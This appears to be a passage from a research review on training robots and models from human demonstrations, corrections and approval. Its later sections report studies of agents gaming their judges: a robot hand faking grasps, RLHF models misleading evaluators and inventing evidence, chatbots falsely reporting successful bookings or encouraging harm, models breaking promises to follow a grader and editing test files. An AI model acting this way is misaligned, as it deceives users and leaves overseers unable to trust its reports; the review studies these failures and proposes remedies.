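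The three tasks were bowling, finding treasure in a maze and catching an opponent in a maze. Zhang and colleagues compared GUIDE with two RL algorithms and with an improved version of Deep TAMER given the same amount of human time. In the maze tasks, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 per cent higher than the same RL algorithm's without guidance, and it matched RL's results in half the training time. In bowling, all the methods did about equally well.

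The strongest results came from the 15 people who did best on tests of reflexes, spatial reasoning and similar skills. The average across all 50 people still clearly beat RL alone in the maze tasks, and it is a better estimate of what an ordinary trainer could achieve. Zhang and colleagues also tested a reward formula written by experts, which they treated as an upper limit on what human scores could achieve. They did not report how long the formula took to write, so the study cannot show whether ten minutes of scoring was a better use of a person's time than writing a formula.

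In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) reused the 50 people's scores and found that people often scored similar behaviour differently at different times. They turned the scores into comparisons between moments no more than about five seconds apart. With a separate reward model for each person, this method improved on GUIDE for the 15 top scorers, but in the treasure task it did slightly worse when all 50 people were included. Combining all 50 models by vote worked best, and in the maze tasks it beat the experts' formula. However, the vote used 500 minutes of human scoring for each maze task, compared with ten for one GUIDE trainer.

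### Differences between operators

If only one operator trained the robot, even 1,000 test trials cannot show how well the method would work with someone else. In a study by Ai and colleagues, three operators with different levels of experience each corrected a robot learning to hang up a mug, over three rounds of 25 attempts. The cumulative share of time under human control fell for all three operators, from 16.1 to 11.8 per cent, from 34.6 to 19.9 per cent and from 16.4 to 14.7 per cent.

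Such figures depend on the operator's patience as well as the robot's skill. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched the same recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced participants, who gave the robot more time to recover. A robot could therefore appear to need less help only because a more experienced person was watching.

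The same person's timing also varies. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked two operators to watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would intervene. More than half of the marked times differed by over a third of a second between viewings, and 13 per cent of one operator's times differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

An operator's demonstrations can also be more useful to one policy than to another. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) compared three ways of displaying a robot hand on screen to the novices controlling it. One display showed the hand as a few dots at its joints and fingertips. Demonstrations given with this display produced the least successful of the three policies (46.3 per cent) when the policies received a detailed 3D image as input, but the most successful (57.3 per cent) when they received the same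 dots. A comparison of operators should therefore use the same display and the same kind of policy for everyone.

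## Failures caused by flawed or missing guidance

A recorded demonstration shows what a person did but not why, so a policy can imitate it closely and still rely on the wrong information. People may also have information that the policy doesn't receive, disagree with one another, demonstrate a poor method, lose concentration or help too much.

### Copying a symptom instead of a cause

Suppose a designer trains a network to imitate a driver using video that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The rule "brake if the light is on" fits almost every frame, so the network can reach a low loss by following it and ignoring pedestrians. On the road, a network that follows this rule never starts braking, because the light comes on only when it brakes.

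The example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), an early study of the problem. A clone drives better when it cannot see the dashboard, although it has less information. The paper cites an earlier driving experiment with the same pattern. A policy that could see the car's recent path predicted held-out recordings better than one that could not, but it needed more than twice as many interventions and had almost twice as many collisions. Testing on held-out recordings cannot reveal the fault, because the misleading cue works there too. The usual sign is a policy that predicts recordings well, performs badly by itself and improves when the designer hides one of its inputs.

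De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, by hiding a random subset during training. With two inputs, the pedestrian and the light, there are four subsets. The designer can then separate cause from symptom in two ways:

- **Trials.** Each version drives for a while. Versions that depend on the light hit the pedestrian, and their low return counts against the light as a cause.
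- **Queries.** An expert says what to do where the versions disagree most, such as when a pedestrian is ahead and the light is off.

With 30 inputs there are over a billion subsets, so the method fits a formula that estimates how much each input adds to the return. On two simple control tasks, tens of trials recovered most of the lost performance. Trials also helped on three Atari games, but queries did not. The method needs each input to describe one thing, so another network must first split an image into separate factors. The researchers also added the misleading cues themselves.

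Recent robot studies have found such cues in ordinary data. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) reports that policies were using the robot's measurements of its own position to repeat the training movements. Removing these measurements from the policy's input raised average success from 0 to 85 per cent when the height changed and from 6 to 64 per cent when the horizontal position changed. This works only if the cameras show everything the task requires.

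Removing harmful demonstrations can also help. In *CUPID* (2025), a robot had to pull out a book in one of two ways, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each way appeared more often with a different background colour, and the policy learned to rely on the colour. The researchers estimated which demonstrations caused failures and removed them. This balanced the colours, and the robot succeeded in 84 per cent of attempts.

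A misleading cue is harder to remove when the policy needs to remember the past. Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, had a simulated robot enter a seven-digit password, which requires keeping track of how many buttons it has pressed. Explicitly training the network to count the presses lowered the success rate from 55.5 to 19.0 per cent. The count was accurate on the expert's recordings but not on the robot's own attempts, which included sequences of events that no demonstration covered.

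Sobol Mark and colleagues instead gave the policy only a few images from key moments, such as when it pressed a button, so attempts with minor differences looked alike. In physical tests, success was 70 per cent higher than with the best alternative. However, someone has to define the key events for each task, and a separate model has to detect them.

A policy with memory can rely on its past actions too little as well as too much. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) found that modern policies often depend on their previous actions less than the expert does. A designer should therefore test whether a policy is copying its past actions before removing history from its input.

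### An expert who knows which door is unlocked

A robot has to leave a room with two identical doors. One door, chosen at random each time, is unlocked. The demonstrator knows which one and walks straight to it. In 100 recordings, about 50 go left and 50 go right, although the robot's view at the start is the same in all of them. A clone trained on these recordings minimizes its loss by giving each door a probability of one half, so its first choice is wrong half the time. After a wrong choice, it has no example to follow, because the demonstrator never tried a locked door.

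The robot should try one door and, if it is locked, go to the other. This always works and takes 1.5 tries on average. More demonstrations of the same kind would never teach the robot this strategy, because none of them includes testing whether a door is locked.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved the general result behind this example:

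imitator's policy(o) = average of the expert's policy over all states that look like o

Here, o is what the learner can observe. The average is harmless if the expert would act the same way in all those states, but useless if the right action depends on something the learner cannot observe.

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) describes a two-armed robot whose operator chose an arm using information that was missing from the robot's camera images. The policy trained on these demonstrations chose the correct arm only 50 per cent of the time. When the demonstrations began with a search that brought this information into view, accuracy rose to 100 per cent.

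Another way to prevent the problem is to give the operator the robot's viewpoint. In *Vision in Action* (2025), operators saw only what the robot saw, so they had to look around for what they needed, and the recordings included this searching. The system's success rate was 45 per cent higher than with fixed chest or wrist cameras. Its operators worked in virtual reality, though, and *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* reports discomfort after about 19 minutes in a headset, compared with 62 minutes at a screen.

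RL can discover the missing test, because the robot gets a reward for leaving through the second door. Weihs and colleagues combine the two kinds of learning:

loss = w × imitation loss + (1 − w) × RL loss

A second network tries to predict the expert's action from the learner's view. While the robot walks towards the doors, the prediction is good, so w is close to 1 and the robot copies the expert. In front of the doors, the prediction is no better than a guess, so w falls and the robot learns from its reward. In simulated tasks, this method did better than imitation, RL or simpler combinations of the two. But where w is low, RL has to find the reward with little help.

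The expert can also label the robot's own attempts, provided the policy remembers them. If the robot has found the left door locked, the right door must be unlocked, so the expert's label after that history is always "go right". Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained policies this way in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration*, using up to about 100 times fewer interactions than RL. On a physical robot that had to work without vision, success was 40 per cent higher than with standard imitation of the expert.

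The resulting policy can take only actions that the expert would take for one door or the other. It would not learn to read a notice showing which door is open, because the expert never needs the notice. It also has to use its memory, which can bring back misleading cues.

Language models have a similar problem when one copy of a model is given the correct solution and teaches another copy that is not. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that the informed teacher wrote shorter solutions and expressed less uncertainty, which could make the student reason worse. Asking the teacher to express more uncertainty only partly solved the problem.

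Knowing the solution may not help the teacher choose a better next step. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) tested this at about 150 points where a model's reasoning had gone wrong. The table shows how often the model reached the right answer after each kind of choice.

| Model size | Student chose the continuation (%) | Informed teacher chose it (%) |
|---|---|---|
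| 1.7 billion parameters | 57.4 | 63.1 |
| 4 billion parameters | 73.7 | 74.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | 80.5 | 79.3 |

Only the improvement for the smallest model was reliable.

### When teachers disagree

Half the drivers in a dataset pass an obstacle by steering 30 degrees left, and the other half steer 30 degrees right. A clone that minimises the squared error in the steering angle compares these options:

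- Steering left has an error of 0 on half the examples and 60², or 3,600, on the rest, so the average is 1,800.
- Driving straight has an error of 30², or 900, on every example.

Driving straight therefore gives the lowest loss, although no driver would do it. *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) produced this failure with 100 demonstrations of pushing an object around an obstacle, half going left and half going right. The cloned policy pushed the object straight into the obstacle. A designer may notice actions that fall halfway between two sensible ones, or a policy that gets worse when the team adds a second competent demonstrator.

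The usual remedy is a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into an action step by step and can represent several choices, but often ends up with only one. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) trained such policies on evenly balanced demonstrations, and on one pushing task the policy took the same option in 97.6 per cent of trials. Settling on one option is fine if the robot only has to pass an obstacle, but it leaves less variety for RL to explore.

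*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the data. Two recordings almost never contain identical image sequences, so the dataset does not show two actions for one situation. The network can fit the data equally well by treating a tiny difference between images as the reason for going left or right.

A policy that keeps both options may also be unreliable. The basic diffusion policy in *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) could turn either way but was inconsistent in complex city driving without a set route. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) found that the success of diffusion policies on common benchmarks does not come from representing several choices. A simpler policy that refines its prediction in two steps did about as well.

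It therefore helps if demonstrators agree on a convention before recording, such as passing on the left unless that side is blocked. This does not help with old recordings, and it is difficult to apply to corrections. *Q-OIL* found that people and the trained policy often preferred different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. A supervisor who sees only the robot's current movement may interrupt a workable plan to impose another. Methods that treat corrections as suggestions reduce the harm.

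### Staying too close to a poor demonstration

In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, policies trained on demonstrations with unnecessary detours kept about 90 per cent of the extra distance. RL can remove a detour, but an imitation loss pulls the policy back towards it.

Suppose the demonstrated route has a return of 0.6 and a shorter one has a return of 0.9. If p is the probability that the policy takes the demonstrated route, and λ is the weight on imitation, training maximises

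0.6p + 0.9(1 − p) + λ log p

The best probability p of taking the worse route is λ/(0.9 − 0.6), capped at 1. With λ = 0.3, the policy always takes the worse route, even if it estimates both returns accurately. With λ = 0.03, it does so only 10 per cent of the time. However, a low λ at the start gives little help to a policy that cannot yet reach the reward.

Designers therefore often reduce λ during training. *Oracle-Guided Masked Contrastive Reinforcement Learning for Visuomotor Policies* (2025) compared three schedules for a policy that imitated an expert program:

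| Schedule for the imitation weight | Problem or benefit |
|---|---|
| Constant | The policy kept depending on the expert and explored too little |
| Falls by 5 per cent every 1,000 steps | The weight fell too fast early on and too slowly later |
| Falls in a straight line | The policy moved gradually from imitation to exploration and performed best |

The second schedule halves the weight after about 13,500 steps but never brings it to zero. A linear schedule reaches zero, but the designer still has to choose when. The Atari tests showed that phasing out imitation can help in *Enduro* and hurt in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

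*ReGIL* (2026) gradually reduces the weight given to imitation and adds the agent's own successful attempts to the examples it imitates. This makes the agent less dependent on the original demonstration, but its early successes may still resemble that demonstration because the demonstrated actions guide early exploration.

If a policy's success levels off near the demonstrator's level, a designer can train a copy of the policy for a while without the imitation loss. If the copy improves, that suggests the imitation loss was limiting the policy.

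Removing the imitation loss may not be enough if the policy has already stopped trying the better option. In an example from Weihs and colleagues, an agent chooses among four doors. The first always gives a reward of 1 but needs a secret code. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and only the expert knows which one gives 2. The expert always opens that door, but a clone of the expert chooses among those three at random, never trying the first, and averages −0.67.

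The learner's best choice is the door with the code, but the clone has learned to avoid it. RL that starts from this clone is worse off than RL from scratch because it has to unlearn the avoidance before it can find the code by chance. With a ten-digit code, each random guess has a one in ten billion chance of being right, so the learner would need a demonstration of the code itself.

### Supervisors who tire or lose concentration

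*Fighting Failures with FIRE* (2020) points out that a person supervising training has to watch constantly, reacts with a delay and cannot know how many corrections the policy will need. If a robot acts ten times a second and its supervisor needs half a second to respond, the robot performs five more actions before the supervisor takes over.

Supervising a robot gets more monotonous as its policy improves. If each attempt takes 40 seconds, the supervisor has something to correct about every 80 seconds when the robot fails half the time, but only about every 67 minutes when it fails once in 100 attempts.

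People are bad at watching for such rare events. *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (Rice University, 2019) describes a study in which 60 drivers monitored a simulated automated car for hazards it could not detect. According to Electronics360, their accuracy fell by 7 to 21 per cent during a 40-minute drive, and most failed to notice vehicles that had stopped dangerously at junctions or intruded into their lane. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar decline in people watching for threat warnings during a simulated drone mission of about 32 minutes.

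These studies did not involve robot training, where a lapse would also affect what the policy learns. RLIF, for example, penalises only the steps that lead to a takeover, so mistakes the supervisor misses go unpenalised. Missed mistakes also lower the intervention rate, so a tired supervisor can make the policy appear to improve.

Even an attentive person may give poor help. In the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues, experienced participants guided the robot away from where it had failed. Novice and intermediate participants often chose badly placed recovery points, which caused detours.

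Short shifts and regular changes of operator are sensible precautions. A designer can also have someone later review a random sample of unaided attempts and count the mistakes the supervisor missed. Automatic requests for help reduce the need to watch, but they don't cover failures the system does not detect, and a supervisor who trusts them may pay even less attention.

### Learning to depend on rescue

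A supervisor who intervenes at the first sign of trouble keeps the robot's mistakes from leading to failure. The data then contain few failures, and the supervisor makes most of the recoveries. The robot may do well throughout training but fail when nobody is there to help.

Automated help can have the same effect. Success on Liu and colleagues' drawer task declined under constant automatic corrections. They suggest that the policy came to rely on the corrections, or that the program mistook small movements for a stall and intervened unnecessarily. Results were also worse when the program stopped too early, switching off after a success with fewer than 50 corrections instead of waiting for one with fewer than ten.

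Rewarding the robot for following corrections can make the problem worse. Suppose each step of a human takeover earns a bonus of 0.1, the takeover lasts ten steps and the discount factor γ is 0.97. The bonuses then add about 0.85 to the value of the action just before the takeover, almost as much as the reward of 1 for finishing the task. An ordinary critic can therefore learn to assign a high value to the mistake that led the person to take over.

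*Q-OIL* avoids this with two critics. One learns only from the task's reward. The other adds the bonus to the steps of the takeover but uses the first critic's estimate for everything that follows, so the bonus doesn't raise the estimated value of the mistake before the takeover. In simulation, success remained stable with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, whereas a version with a single critic failed when the bonus was large.

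A policy that is becoming independent should need less help over time. In *ARMADA* (2025), the intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds, compared with 8.8 points for the earlier system Sirius, although ARMADA needed more help at first. A falling rate suggests progress, but a test without a supervisor is still needed to show that the policy can work alone.

The procedure that Zhao and colleagues gave their operators lets the robot make some mistakes:

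1. Intervene fully in the first three to five attempts, and complete the task each time.
2. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, let it explore until the attempt times out.
3. If it repeatedly goes badly off course, start intervening early.

They acknowledge that people cannot follow these rules strictly while supervising a robot. Failed attempts also take time, and the second rule is suitable only where failure does no damage. If a mistake could break the robot or injure someone, the operator has to step in, and the policy can learn about the consequences more safely in a simulator.

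## Failures caused by the agent learning to satisfy its judge

When a person's approval replaces a sparse true reward, the agent's reward depends on what the person sees and believes. RL then reinforces any behaviour that makes a good impression, even if it fails at the task.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the comparison method of Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot hand trained to grasp objects. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. Movements that happened to look like a grasp won more comparisons, and RL made them more common, so the hand could learn this without understanding people or cameras.

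### When looking successful pays better

Suppose a robot has to pick up a cup, and a person judges each attempt through one camera. The person always judges real grasps and obvious failures correctly, but mistakes a hovering gripper for a grasp 90 per cent of the time. The robot currently grasps the cup in 60 per cent of its attempts.

| Policy | Average true reward | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
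| Try to grasp the cup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Hover in front of the cup | 0 | 0.90 |
| Try to grasp it, and hover if that fails | 0.60 | 0.96 |

Hovering never succeeds, but it gets 50% more approval than a real attempt. The third policy gets the most approval, and its failures are harder to notice because the robot does pick up the cup most of the time.

The difference is largest early in training. A robot that grasps the cup in 1 per cent of attempts averages 0.01 for trying and 0.90 for hovering. With a sparse true reward, this robot would learn very slowly but would never learn to hover.

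Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the general rule. If the person sees only part of what happens, learning from comparisons trains the agent to maximise

G_obs = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

Here o is what the person sees, s is a sequence of events that might have produced it, B(s | o) is the probability the person assigns to s, and G(s) is the true return of s. The agent therefore maximises the person's estimate of the return.

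One of their examples is an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Doing nothing is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −1, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −2, because the user cannot tell what went wrong. A person who sees no error message may suspect, with probability h, that the assistant hid one rather than did nothing, so they estimate the return as −2h. If h is 0.2, the estimate is −0.4, and hiding the error scores better than showing it. Showing it scores better only if h exceeds 0.5.

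Lang and colleagues proved that if a policy trained this way falls short of the best one, it makes its results look better than they are, gives up some performance to impress the judge (for example, by filling a log with unnecessary detail), or does both. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, a judge whose choices follow a version of the Bradley–Terry formula, and that a given situation looks the same to the judge every time it occurs.

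### Wrong answers that people accept

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this effect with human evaluators. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a language model with a reward model built from human judgements. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs.

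Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to evaluate each answer, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to evaluate each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RL. The study used 250 questions for each task.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and the other on chatbot users' general preferences. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had shown that people relied on a few simple tests. The table gives results before and after RL, in per cent. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.

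| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RL (558 seconds compared with 540), so they had not become careless. After RL, the model's arguments were more consistent, its invented evidence was more convincing and its programs were harder to read. One faulty program passed all four of an evaluator's tests, which left the evaluator completely confident that it was correct, but it passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set.

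The way the researchers trained the model may explain much of this, because a model that cannot work out the right answer can increase its reward only by giving answers that sound right. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage during RL. The language model saw only the beginning of the passage, which lacked the information needed to answer in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

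Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer language model and several smaller fixes. As the reward rose, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing text therefore explains the low accuracy, but it may not be the only reason the original model became misleading. They did not repeat the human evaluation or the other two cases.

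*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original researchers, who point out that popular training software often cuts off long texts. They deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real people have no time to check a long article for every answer. Their evaluators did accept more wrong answers, so the danger is real when a judge lacks information. But the training conditions strongly favoured persuasion, and the error rates are a poor guide for projects with better-informed reward models.

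### Influencing the people who give feedback

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in products trained on users' ratings. Users are easier to exploit than paid evaluators because the model talks to the person who will rate it and can adapt to them.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this failure with users simulated by other language models. They repeatedly retrained a small, safety-trained chatbot on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it admitted the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded or to talk them out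 of the trip.

In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Williams and colleagues had arranged for users who went ahead to enjoy it and give higher ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which raised its ratings by making users more likely to go ahead. The researchers call this particular set-up unrealistic.

One study tested a therapy chatbot with simulated users, only 2 per cent of whom would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original chatbot. The study shows that training can produce this behaviour if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real people would do so.

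### Siding with the grader

A language model may also learn to act on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the process that scores its work during training, and is often automated. A model that follows its developer's wishes and one that follows the grader's behave alike as long as the two agree, so Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, set them against each other:

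1. Write thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, about what the grader rewards and what the company's leaders want.
2. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and the leaders want honesty.
3. Train a second copy on documents in which these preferences are the other way round.
4. Give both copies the same task and compare their behaviour.

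They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one RL run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, in per cent.

| Stage of the RL run | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
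|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

The researchers' main measure compares odds, which makes results near 0 or 100 per cent easier to compare with the rest. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68.

Højmark and colleagues also varied harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions more often followed the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leaders or a fictional EU law. The model's choices among the other three changed much less, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general. The increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others.

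This is good evidence that RL can increase a model's tendency to follow its grader, but it comes from one run and mostly short programming tasks. The documents also needed a lot of adjustment before the method worked reliably. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise less often than usual, so the differences between the two copies are more informative than the percentages.

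### How far this carries over to robots and games

Any agent that learns from approval can exploit a blind spot in its judge. The robot hand did this without language, and the Atari agents that exploited fixed reward models did something similar. A robot's judge may see a two-second clip from one camera, and can miss as much as someone reading a long text in three minutes. Automatic success detectors, such as the classifier in HIL-SERL, could share the person's blind spots if they use the same images.

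An agent needs more information to adapt to a particular judge. A small network that sees only a socket and the positions of the robot's joints has little information about who is judging or what that person believes. A robot model built on a pretrained language model might have more, especially if it can see or talk to its operator. The studies by Wen, Williams and Højmark did not test robots, so they are a reason to check robots for such behaviour but do not show how common it is in them. In games, the check is easy when the developer can compare the judge's approval with the real score.

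### Choosing when to be judged

Active queries add another risk, because an agent that controls when a person judges it can increase its reward by choosing favourable moments. Suppose approval earns 1, disapproval earns −1 and an attempt that nobody judges earns 0. A robot that succeeds in 60 per cent of attempts and always asks for a verdict averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it asks only after successes, it averages 0.6, although it has not become better at the task. It could raise its average further by also asking after failures in which its gripper hides the object and the person mistakes the attempt for a success.

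This risk is greatest when RL also trains the decision to ask. ThriftyDAgger and SPARQ instead decide when to ask using rules that the designer sets in advance. Even with such rules, if the system penalises questions or takeovers, the policy may learn to avoid whatever triggers them without fixing the underlying mistake.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn what to value while already acting on it. In its example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking would bring the child a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the mother would recommend banking and the father medicine, the child can get the larger reward by asking the mother. The paper calls such a process riggable because the agent's actions change which reward it should expect to learn.

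An agent can still manipulate what it is rewarded for, even when its actions leave the average unchanged. In a second example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. White and black are still equally likely to be the rewarded colour, but the agent can now collect its reward by losing on purpose. To prevent this, the reward must depend only on facts that the agent can discover but not change. For instance, if both parents would always give the same advice, asking either one only reveals that advice.

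Another line of theory distinguishes the rewards an agent earns from the rewards it sees. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can press a button to see its rewards, but receives a penalty while the monitoring is on. The task's rewards count whether or not the agent sees them, so it cannot turn a failure into a success by switching off the monitoring. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) applies the same principle to a human supervisor who leaves the room, and has the agent assume the worst about actions whose results it can never observe.

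A similar rule, counting every unjudged attempt as a failure, would help with the robot in the first example. If it asked only after successes, it would again average 0.2. The robot could still ask at misleading moments, so someone else should choose at least some of the moments at random.

These arguments about agents that choose their own queries are theoretical. In the observed cases (the robot hand, the reading and programming tasks, and the simulated users), the agent did not decide when it would be judged.

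### Judging the real outcome

The most direct remedy is to reward the actual outcome. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for correct answers, accuracy rose while human approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose much less than after training on approval. For the robot with the cup, a scale under the table could confirm that the cup was no longer on the table.

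The agent must not be able to tamper with the check. Højmark and colleagues examined two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks with automatic tests, and both had learned to edit the test files. Checking the outcome also makes rewards rare again, so the agent may need demonstrations or corrections to reach its first successes.

### Giving the judge a better view

OpenAI fixed the grasping problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth, but it gives no figures for the improvement. In the cup example, suppose a second camera reduces approval of hovering from 90 to 10 per cent. Real attempts then get more approval than hovering if the robot succeeds 60 per cent of the time, but not if it is a beginner that succeeds 1 per cent of the time. Training the robot on demonstrations first would help, because its real attempts would get more approval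 from the start.

If the person cannot be given a better view, the learning algorithm can account for what they could not see. Lang and colleagues improved performance this way in small proof-of-concept experiments. But the designer has to know what the person believes about the hidden events, and in some cases even unlimited comparisons cannot identify the true reward.

### Fresh labels and help for evaluators

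Fresh labels can stop an agent from exploiting its reward model, as in the Atari tests, but not if the behaviour also fools the person giving the labels. Christiano and colleagues collected labels throughout training, at a rate that fell by about half each time the number of training steps doubled. Their evidence that this works better than collecting every label at the start came from tests in which a program gave the labels.

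Evaluators can get help from other programs that write test cases, criticise an answer or argue the opposite side. Wen and colleagues list these ideas but note that few studies have tested them on misleading errors. They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but was little better than chance on their own model.

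A second judge can also push the agent towards subtler behaviour. When Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about its bookings but learned to steer users away from booking. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75 per cent of the data, though it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests.

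People can also check a random sample of approved attempts more thoroughly. If the robot tries to grasp the cup and hovers when it fails, 37.5 per cent of its approved attempts are false successes, so ten careful checks have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the harmful behaviour affects only 2 per cent of users, ten checks have an 18 per cent chance of including an affected user. Checks should then focus on the people or situations most at risk.

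### Keeping the true reward alongside approval

Approval can guide an agent while the sparse true reward still defines success. With approval alone, a robot that always hovers earns 0.90 and a perfect one earns 1.00, so learning to grasp adds only 0.10. If a real grasp earns another 1, the perfect robot earns 2.00. But a robot that never tries to grasp will not discover the extra reward, and one that sometimes fails can still gain approval by hiding its failures.

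GUIDE added people's scores to a sparse reward and did better than RL alone in its maze tasks, but this does not show whether combining scores with a reward prevents deception.

In theory, potential-based shaping could remove the incentive to hover. The designer would use each state's predicted approval as its potential and set the potential to zero when the attempt ends. If we ignore the discount factor γ, a robot would gain 0.90 by moving into the hovering position and lose it at the end, so which policy is best would depend only on the true reward.
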